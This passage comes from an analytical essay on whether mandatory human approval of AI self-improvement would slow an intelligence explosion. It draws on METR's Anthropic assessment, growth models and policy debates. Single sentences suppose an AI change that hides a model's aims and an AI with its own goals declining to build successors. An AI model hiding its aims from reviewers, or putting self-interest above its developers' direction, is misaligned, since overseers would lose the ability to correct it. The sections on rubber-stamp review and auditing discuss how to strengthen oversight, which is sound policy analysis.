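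A shortage of data might therefore hold back AI's usefulness in medicine without slowing the feedback loop much. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets better at improving algorithms but not at most other valuable work. In that case, an approval rule could still slow the feedback loop.

### Work that is hard to automate

Even if AI does most research tasks almost instantly, the remaining tasks take as long as before, which limits the overall speedup. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous and people do the other 10% at their old speed, the whole job goes ten times faster. If AI handles only half, the job goes at most twice as fast.

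In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, uses the law to argue that AI will speed up its own development without causing a sudden takeoff. He agrees that models are becoming central to building their successors, but he expects friction from three sources to reduce the gains, so that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

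One limit is that AI can automate only narrow research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a better score doesn't always make a model more useful. The best human researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the stage after the main training run, is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about "AutoML", software for automatically designing models, which never changed his job.

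Lambert considers the most serious friction to be that each extra agent adds less than the last. Copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas, and the same few people have to supervise them all. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some researchers can keep 30 or 40 busy, but Lambert doubts that many people could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day.

The last is that people control the resources. Research leaders decide who gets chips and which projects to back, and Lambert thinks they are unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars of compute to use entirely on their own. This comes close to an informal approval rule for the largest projects. Lambert doesn't consider it a substantial friction, which is a reason to doubt that a formal rule would slow things down much.

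Cunningham and colleagues use a small model to reach a similar conclusion about uneven automation. Suppose training a system involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to almost nothing, the total falls by only about half. The result is what they call a growth spurt, in which progress is very fast for a while and then stalls until AI starts improving the other process too.

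How long such a stall would last depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better AI as both getting more research out of the same chips and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, the maximum speed-up under Amdahl's law rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. The model leaves out compute for experiments and training by design, so it can't be used to tell whether that compute would become the limit. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

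Peter Salib, a law professor, suggests another limit in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Like people, an AI system with its own goals would face the risk that a more capable successor might not share those goals and could defeat it. Unless the system knew how to align its successor, it would have reason not to build one. If he is right, some systems might hold back from building successors even without a rule. But the argument is about systems that act on their own goals, and AI systems already help build their successors when companies tell them to.

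### The time people spend directing AI

One company study found that Anthropic's agents already spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If that figure is right, another human step may add little. A researcher who reads the results and picks the ideas for the next training run is already making most of the decision that an approval requirement calls for. As long as people still make those choices, the requirement mostly formalizes them.

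Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a two-hour game to explore how this would feel with much better AI (Kwa 2026). Three colleagues played themselves at work, using AI agents with a "time horizon" of 200 hours. This means the agents would succeed half the time at well-defined tasks that take a skilled person 200 hours, and 80% of the time at tasks that take 40 hours. Real systems had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, when he ran the game. The players wrote down what they and their agents did each hour, and Kwa decided how well the agents performed.

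Most people estimated that they would get three to five times as much done as with their real tools. Kwa calculates that if a 17-fold longer horizon makes the team three times faster, speed is proportional to the horizon raised to the power of 0.39, so doubling the horizon would make the team only about 31% faster. The estimates are guesses about two simulated days at an organisation that tests AI models rather than building them, and Kwa warns that optimism may have inflated them.

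The players' accounts of what slowed them down are more informative than the number. Agents carried out ideas as soon as the players had them, so the players spent their time understanding results, checking work and deciding what to do next. One player was fully occupied just trying to understand what his colleagues' agents had built. Tom Cunningham, lead author on the economics paper, also played and concluded that human feedback would be the bottleneck.

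Kwa then sketched a timetable for a future research project lasting about 42 days. Agents work for only about eight hours of that time, apart from running the tests. Three rounds of review at the end, two by METR's leadership and one by the AI company whose model the team tested, take 22 days. Earlier, the team waits ten days for access to an unreleased model and fine-tunes other models in the meantime. Faster access alone wouldn't shorten the project, because the fine-tuning would still take ten days.

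On this timetable, people are the slowest part of the project even without an approval rule, as sceptics predict. But the same 22 days show how much human review can delay a project when work must wait for it and everything else is nearly instant.

Ordinary waits for people could get shorter. Cunningham imagined reports that arrive with the agent's best guess at each reviewer's comments, so that he could revise a draft several times before sending it out. Kwa expected researchers to start long experiments before knowing whether they would need them. Under an approval requirement, agents could also predict reviewers' comments to prepare better proposals, but they would still need a person's actual approval.

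### What METR found inside Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these limits into a rough test. Progress would keep accelerating, even with no growth in staff or computing power, if each one-point gain on a general index of AI capabilities raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, compared with the fourfold gain the threshold requires.

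They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself in September 2026. But they also say that the return has been rising and that the calculation is rough, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Even a loop below the threshold can speed up progress while companies keep adding researchers and chips.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, suggests that the company's AI progress has sped up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and reviewing internal data on training, compute and unreleased models. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that the company was improving its models on well-specified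 tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster and so could not explain the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. If that share is right, Anthropic would have sped up by about 18% without AI, instead of 90%. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

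The measurement may overstate the improvement, since the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may also understate the future pace, which could rise further as AI takes over more of the research. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team disagreed on some points.

In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model gave a far higher figure, saying they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain isn't the company's. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a separate note, Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents had made researchers more than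 twice as productive. He assumes that the code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

These figures use different starting points, so they can be compared only loosely with the 1.9. Still, if individual work became several times faster while the company's progress only doubled, other steps must have held that progress back. The sceptics may be right about this at Anthropic, even in a year of rapid acceleration. Lambert also expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, and it is too early to judge his forecast of slower gains afterwards.

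METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop capabilities advancing over the next 12 months. This finding is harder to reconcile with the case that other limits already set the pace. But METR said it lacked confidence in the finding and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, METR says, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.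 The public therefore has to trust the judgement of METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations but relies on AI companies for access to their models.

The internal data also matter because public information can lag behind. Anthropic had previously reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. METR judged that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR added in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Estimates based on what companies have made public, like the 9% return, may be out of date in the same way.

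If METR is roughly right, the company advanced about twice as fast even though people still chose and directed much of the research and experiments still needed chips. This counts against the idea that existing limits will hold progress steady without a further rule, although those limits may have slowed it.

A deliberate approval rule might still work. Anthropic's researchers were using AI to get more done. They could leave one agent waiting while others carried on, and skip a check that wasn't worth the time. An approval requirement would remove that freedom for every change it covered.

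Even without other significant bottlenecks, approval would not necessarily become one. A 20-day review might delay Anthropic by 20 days or not at all, depending on how long its experiments and training runs take and which of them can continue during the review.

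## The case against relying on human approval

If approval becomes the slowest step, every extra day of review delays the next generation of AI by a day. Supporters of the rule want this delay. Some critics doubt it would happen, because they expect reviewers to start approving changes with little scrutiny. Others would rather ban self-improvement or cap its speed than depend on anyone's consent. A third group thinks the delay would do harm.

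### Approval as a formality

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and two partner organisations launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. One example it gives is a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". The campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line, and it credits this one to Chinese and American scientists. The 2024 IDAIS statement from Beijing was stricter. It made no exception for small improvements and asked for human assistance as well as approval, whereas a signature could be enough under the newer wording.

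When the organisers announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked why the list had no line against superintelligence, and was told that the self-improvement line covers its precursors. The reader replied that AI companies already use AI to write code, help design hardware and run evaluations, so the line might forbid only fully autonomous self-improvement. A company could then comply by having a person approve the AI's decisions without scrutinising them. The reader doubted that this would delay an intelligence explosion much, especially at the companies in the greatest hurry.

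*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) helps explain why human approval might become a rubber stamp just when it begins to matter. It describes three functions companies can hand over to AI agents: doing the research, reviewing it and making the decisions, including whether to go ahead. As agents take over the work, the remaining human steps become bottlenecks. Each day of review then gives competitors a day to gain ground, and the companies expect that an early lead could become a lasting one.

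A company can speed up its reviewers without breaking a rule that humans must approve every change. Suppose ten reviewers receive ten proposals a day, so each proposal gets eight hours of review. AI agents then become 20 times as productive and submit 200 a day. To keep up, the reviewers can spend only 24 minutes on each. A human still approves every change, but most of the delay is gone. According to Chan and colleagues, a company that automates its research may also employ fewer researchers, which leaves fewer people to check the results, and those who remain may become careless when they are short of time.

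*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human review in general becomes a formality once the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. The argument assumes that review capacity grows slowly and that an open population of submitters can easily produce more material. The second assumption only partly fits an AI company, whose agents can easily produce proposals but can submit only as many as the company allows. The company could limit submissions to the number its reviewers can read properly, which would restore the delay. The objection is that it would have strong reasons to avoid that delay.

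Supporters can answer that reviewers can be checked. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the Beijing rule should stand until there is a strong safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe. Until then, auditors would test whether people at the company understand the research that AI has done. The audits could also slow approval, because a reviewer who has to explain a change that takes a day to understand can't approve it in 24 minutes.

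People could game the audits by cramming beforehand or by using AI tools to answer the questions. Cramming would undermine the delay less, because reviewers would still have to spend the time, whereas a reviewer who gets the answers from an AI tool saves that time and learns nothing. Neither tactic would shorten a fixed minimum wait. The objection that approval would become a formality therefore applies most strongly to a rule that requires only signatures. Audits and minimum waits make approval harder to rush, though the company may come under pressure to drop those too.

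### Banning autonomous self-improvement

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in an Associated Press story published by Fortune, *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Someone who agrees with him may see little point in a rule that allows such self-improvement whenever a person approves it.

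Replacing an approval process with a ban on recursive self-improvement would require defining the term. According to Fortune, some AI companies count any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others count only AI that works fully autonomously. The broad definition would outlaw the way the leading companies already work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, notes that for years people have used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. If the ban used the narrow definition, a company might be able to avoid it by having a human make a single decision, so the ban would be little stricter than an approval requirement.

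The effect of a ban on autonomous AI research depends on how the ban defines autonomy. According to Anthropic's automation index, a ban on full autonomy would have stopped none of the company's research in August 2026, but one that also covered the next level down, where Claude leads and a human supervises, would have stopped about a quarter of it.

The reader on LessWrong proposed two solutions. Regulators could measure how autonomous a company's research is and allow only research that is "somewhat autonomous". Or they could ignore the research method and set a limit at a dangerous level of capability, measured by tests of long real-world tasks such as running a small business. That limit would apply no matter who made or approved the improvement.

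Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the improvements counter in 2001, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call for nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better AI algorithms. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They think its arrival would almost certainly mean doom. If they are right, a well-informed reviewer would refuse every change that brought it closer, so an approval requirement would amount to a ban. But a reviewer who was mistaken or under pressure could approve a change that would still be illegal under a ban.

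A milder proposal would forbid developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. This is also a kind of approval requirement, but the scientific community would make one very large decision instead of a company's reviewers making thousands of small ones. Reviewers would no longer have to keep up with the AI's changes, but someone would have to decide when scientists agree.

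Any ban also needs inspectors. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a few people can work on algorithms with ordinary computers. In the discussion of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, one commenter noted that the Biological Weapons Convention had no means of verification and that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme while party to it. The organisers agreed that verification was essential, and the call suggests an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

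Supporters of approval can reply that a company could adopt their rule now, while a worldwide ban needs a treaty and an inspection system that don't exist. This is a good argument for starting with approval, but it doesn't show that approval would be enough, particularly if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky and Soares think.

### Limiting the rate of progress

Another option Chan and colleagues list for policymakers is a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Suppose the limit is two software doublings a year. A developer that has used up both by March must wait until January to deploy another, even if its reviewers have approved every change. Under an approval requirement with no such limit, the same developer could deploy ten doublings in a year if someone approved each one.

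A limit on the rate of capability gains still works when reviewers are too generous, but it doesn't address dangers that don't show up as a gain in capability. A change that made a model better at hiding its aims might leave its test scores the same, so the limit wouldn't block it. An approval requirement would at least give a person the chance to refuse the change.

Enforcing the two rules also takes different information. To enforce an approval requirement, a regulator has to know which changes AI systems made, who approved each one and whether any took effect before approval. Most of this is record-keeping, but the regulator also has to check whether the records are complete and the reviewers did their job. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they decide to expand internal use of a new system, where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions and how people oversee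 it.

A regulator enforcing a rate limit needs a way to measure how much the software has improved, and there is no agreed measure. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how a single measure should weigh gains in efficiency against gains in capability. Measures of efficiency alone also give very different results. They cite one estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, which is roughly a sixfold gain each year. They cite another that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, though cheaper hardware accounts for part of that. If the law allowed a tenfold gain each year, the industry would be within the limit on the first measure but could exceed it by a factor of up to 90 on the second.

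The regulator would also have to measure quickly. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks and still left wide uncertainty. If software were doubling every month, it would double two and a half times during an assessment of that length. And a company close to the limit would have a reason not to look hard for new abilities in its own models.

Under any rule, much of the evidence exists only inside the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent auditors or supervisors could work within some of them, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at power plants. They also warn that a government could abuse a poorly designed rule by slowing every company except one it favours. Approval by officials carries more of this risk than a published limit, because an official can refuse one company's proposal for reasons that are hard to check.

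Human approval can begin before there is an agreed measure of software progress, since a reviewer can refuse a change for any good reason. Supporters can also combine it with a rate limit. The limit would restrain reviewers who approve too much, and the reviewers could stop dangerous changes that the limit would miss. But most of the slowdown in AI would then come from the limit.

### The cost of delay

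Even if requiring human approval did slow progress, the delay might do harm. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares developing it to risky heart surgery. A patient who puts off the operation may get a better surgeon, but may also die waiting.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. Superintelligence either kills everyone at once or lowers death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would extend life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the break-even risk falls to 33%.

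That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research advances and asks how long to wait. His answer, rearranged, is to keep waiting as long as

**p · s > m₀ · (1 − p) − m₁**

Here p is the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and s is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch. The left side is the risk that another year of safety work removes. The right side is roughly the share of people who would die that year because the launch was delayed.

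If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting another year removes about 2.1 percentage points of risk but loses about 1.9 points to ordinary deaths. Waiting is therefore barely worthwhile, and the best delay is about eight months. If the risk is 5%, a year's wait removes only half a point and loses 2.3, so under the model it is better to launch at once. The table gives results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a range of cases.

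| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Many of these delays are longer than an approval rule would probably add. In Lifland's modelling, for example, a 60-to-90-day waiting period added about two months. Someone who thinks the risk is at least 20% and safety research is making decent progress could accept Bostrom's model and still support a delay of that length. The model counts against approval if the risk is already low or if the extra time would hardly reduce it.

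The model also overstates the harm of waiting in the early years. It turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. The constant rate is too high for the near future because most people now alive will die when they are much older. With the actual death rate, the best delay in the 20% example would be several years instead of eight months.

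The timing of the delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after systems capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI) exist, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He suggests weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of slower but still fast progress. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI sooner than the world otherwise would and then pause for months or a few years.

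This favours an approval requirement that causes little delay now and more later. The requirement might work that way without anyone planning it, if review becomes the slowest step only after AI has sped up the others. But if reviewers held up today's weaker systems for years, the delay would come when, on Bostrom's account, it improves safety less.

Another of his models adds safety tests, which more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. The best policy in this model is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, which no fixed delay can do. This is an argument for approval over a set waiting period, provided that reviewers are willing to act on the results rather than approve everything.

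Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later ones, or create paperwork that slows useful applications without reducing the danger. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. He is more favourable to a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A company that required human approval on its own would be pausing in this way, but Bostrom estimates that current leads are only a few months.

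He also worries that a short pause might never end, because people often put off an unpleasant step again and again. An approval requirement makes such delay easy, since no change happens until someone acts. The people who decide may also be neither very old nor very ill, so they may have less to lose from waiting than many of those affected. A deadline for each decision would help, as long as missing it didn't count as approval.

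Requiring human approval could also delay defences against AI's dangers. An AI system that found a way to train more honest models would have to wait for approval, and Bostrom notes that more advanced AI might help to counter dangers from the AI that already exists. How much this matters varies by field. In cyber security, Chan and colleagues observe, threats and defences could both advance at the speed of AI, so a delay might hold back both. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a delay helps the defenders because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one by one. Reviewers could also consider safety improvements first, though developers would then be tempted to describe every improvement as a safety improvement.

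Supporters of human approval reply that a 60-day delay to self-improvement would cause fewer deaths than the roughly 10 million that occur in 60 days at current rates. Superintelligence couldn't prevent every death, and an approval requirement would restrict only changes to AI systems, so scientists could keep using approved models to look for new drugs.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper does favour hurrying towards AGI in many scenarios, but it also favours a pause afterwards, and Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The analysis counts only the interests of people alive today. In what appears to be his own comment under the forum version, Bostrom writes that he would not argue that this is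 the correct moral standpoint. If future generations count as well, extinction is a far greater loss, and Bostrom cites his own work from 2003 to show that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make it less likely. On that view, a two-month delay for review would be a small loss if it reduced the risk.

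## How much delay approval adds in models of software-only progress

Whether approval is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how much delay it would add, which depends on how fast software would improve without it. Several researchers have modelled progress after AI takes over all AI research. None of their models includes human approval, but they give a starting speed and a rate of acceleration, so anyone can add a wait for approval to the models and calculate the delay.

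### Progress without approval

Chan and colleagues offer the simplest forecast. They start with training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, the recent pace, and assume each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. By then, software advances as much in about five weeks as it would in a year at today's pace. They also assume that returns don't fall and that neither computing power nor data runs short.

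The 76% comes from averaging estimates that Ho and Whitfill (2025) made in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. They looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. For each field, they compared how fast software improved with how fast the number of published papers grew, using papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates of r, the returns to research effort, run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model is right, are much wider. The interval for language models is about 1.07 to 3.21. In the other two fields, the lower ends are 0.73 and 0.38, values at which progress would fizzle.

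Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill admit. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections, which came largely from computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out. So they also measured effort using OpenAI's computing budget and staff since late 2022. On those figures, software improved about threefold a year while computing spending grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, their formula puts r at about 0.96, just below the dividing line. This measure is also incomplete, because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on.

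A bigger correction applies to both measures because computing power stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion. If computing power contributes two-thirds of the research effort, only the remaining third responds to the extra labour, and r falls to a third of its original value. Ho and Whitfill point out that this would put all their estimates of r below 1. Chan and colleagues did not apply this correction when they forecast a tenfold pace.

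The estimates could also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly during the years they cover and some of the gains they attribute to research may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer beats older designs by a large margin at large scale but by much less at small scale. The estimates could instead be too low, because most leave out progress after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning and tools. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but a genius may be able to do what no number of mediocre researchers could.

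Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates the size of these corrections. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because a gain in training efficiency can produce better researchers as well as more of them, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments will stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers will no longer get ever-larger machines on which to find new techniques. Finally, they lower it to a median of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, to account for the easy improvements that people will have used up by 2030.

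Most of those steps are guesses, and their size explains much of the gap between the two articles. Davidson and Houlden nearly triple the estimate with upward adjustments, then cut the result by a little under 60% to account for computing power. Ho and Whitfill cut the estimate by two-thirds and make no upward adjustments. Neither choice is obviously wrong, so r could easily be above or below 1.

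Acceleration is only part of the Forethought model, which begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, because the extra researchers share the same chips and duplicate one another's work. They drew on several sources, including a survey of five AI researchers who, when asked directly, guessed that AI progress as a whole would be five times faster. Davidson and Houlden convert this to ten times faster for software. A simple economic model gave an estimate of 15 times.

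After the initial jump, each doubling of software changes the length of the next one:

**next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))**

The new symbol, p, measures how much a larger workforce helps. At the median value of 0.3, twice as many researchers working in parallel make progress only about 1.23 times as fast. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so progress accelerates only slightly. Most of the speed in the median case comes from the initial jump. The model also lowers r with each doubling until it reaches zero at a limit on how good software can get. Davidson and Houlden place that limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten away.

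Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates took place within a single year, and in about 20% at least ten years did. "AI progress" here includes the contribution of more computing power, which they assume is half the total, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software gains. A version that also simulates the gradual approach to full automation raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, though it uses more aggressive inputs. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

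They also say that their scenario has no pauses for people to understand new developments, make systems safe or assess legal risk. Their 60% forecast therefore applies to a company that has already decided not to wait for people to do these things.

### Delays already in the loop

Some published work does examine delays, though the delays come from machine processes. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists the time lags in each feedback loop. For software, these range from days for fine-tuning to three months for a main training run. The paper predicts that anyone in a hurry will work first on the improvements with the shortest lags, then move to slower ones as those run out. This analysis, too, sets aside human bottlenecks such as regulation.

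Approval would change that order of work. Waiting a month for approval would add a third to a three-month training run, but it would make a one-week fine-tuning job take about five times as long. If every change needed the same wait, quick improvements would lose most of their advantage, and developers would have more reason to work on large ones.

Retraining is the closest published analogue to a wait in every cycle. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the case where each software improvement has to go into a newly trained model before it can help with the next. Its first conclusion is that retraining makes surprisingly little difference. Suppose software must double five times before the pace of progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. Developers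 can halve the training time by using one more software doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computing power. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

A second calculation gives a much larger delay. It assumes that full automation arrives suddenly, with software already improving about ten times as fast as today, while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before software reaches infinity in the model, a point used to mark the end of the explosion.

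| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With a first training run of 30 days | With a first training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If training runs start at 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. Some of the extra time comes from slower research rather than waiting, because the version with retraining uses half its computing power for training. The two calculations differ so much because the first assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as automation approaches, so the runs are already short by the time progress is very fast.

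In both calculations, though, software keeps accelerating, because better software makes training faster. Better software doesn't speed up a person's decision, at least if the person has to think it through unaided. A fixed approval time should therefore slow the acceleration and, unlike retraining, end it.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out the mathematics behind this. The standard growth equation treats feedback as instantaneous, so that each tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next. But an AI system has to find an improvement and put it into use before it can benefit from it. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and argues that most models have neglected it.

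If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of generations fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount of progress, so the standard equation's prediction of infinite progress no longer holds, whatever the value of r.

Growth could still be extremely fast. Ord distinguishes the generation time from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each cycle achieves. Suppose every cycle takes a month. If each one doubles the software, growth is exponential. But if the first cycle doubles it, the second quadruples it and the third multiplies it by 16, the time per doubling falls from a month to half a month and then to a quarter, and growth that continues this way is faster than any exponential. A fixed approval time therefore means a fixed doubling time only if the amount of improvement approved at once doesn't grow.

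Ord considers steady improvement in each cycle quite plausible. He describes an explosion in which AI first shortens the generation time from human to machine speed, so growth accelerates. Once the generation time can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then flattens later as software approaches its limits. Approval could keep the generation time at human speed, preventing most of the acceleration. Ord mentions human control and monthly speed limits as possible restrictions but doesn't model either.

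### A fixed approval time for each doubling

The simplest way to add approval is to make every software doubling wait for a fixed time, a, before it can contribute to the next one, and to assume that research stops during the wait. No published model does this, so the calculations that follow are only an illustration. They use r = 1.5, λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes three months without approval. The time for doubling number n is then

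**3 × 2^(−(n − 1)/3) + a months**

The first part is research, which takes 79% as long each time, and the second is approval, which always takes the same time.

| Approval time per doubling | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Fastest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 0.375 months | 13.1 months | no limit |
| Half a month | 3.5 months | 0.875 months | 18.1 months | 24 doublings a year |
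| 1 month | 4 months | 1.375 months | 23.1 months | 12 doublings a year |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3.375 months | 43.1 months | 4 doublings a year |

Ten doublings multiply software by about 1,000. A one-month approval for each doubling adds ten months to the time this takes, and the proportional delay grows as the doublings get faster. The first doubling takes a third longer than it would without approval, while the tenth takes 3.7 times as long. The next ten doublings would take about 1.3 months in total without approval and 11.3 months with it.

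The pace levels off because research eventually takes almost no time. By the twentieth doubling, AI would need about a day to find the improvement, and less for each one after that, but people would still take a month to approve each one. Growth therefore settles at one doubling per approval period, and adding AI researchers or speeding them up has almost no further effect.

The same approval time matters much less if r is low. In the next table, the first doubling again takes three months without approval, and each approval takes one month.

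| r | Ten doublings without approval | Ten doublings with approval | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 160 months | 170 months | 6% |
| 1 | 30 months | 40 months | 33% |
| 1.2 | 19 months | 29 months | 53% |
| 1.5 | 13 months | 23 months | 76% |
| 1.9 | 10 months | 20 months | 97% |

This somewhat supports the claim that people could adopt an approval rule before they know how fast progress will be. The rule adds little to an already slow process if software progress slows down, but takes up a growing share of the time if progress accelerates. The maximum pace under the rule doesn't depend on r. Even at r = 0.7, though, the rule delays each doubling, and any benefits that come with it, by a month.

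The amount of acceleration also depends on λ. In the illustration, the pace doubles with every three software doublings, while Forethought's rough median for an explosion is every five. At Forethought's median, ten doublings would take 17.4 months without approval and 27.4 months with a one-month approval. The delay is still ten months, but it is smaller relative to the time without approval.

Adding the same one-month wait per doubling to Chan and colleagues' forecast changes its main result. The nine doublings would take about 26 months instead of 17, and software progress would never reach ten times today's pace. A doubling now takes 4.5 months, so a one-month approval limits progress to 4.5 times today's pace, even with unlimited AI labour. To reach ten times, people would have to approve each doubling in less than two weeks.

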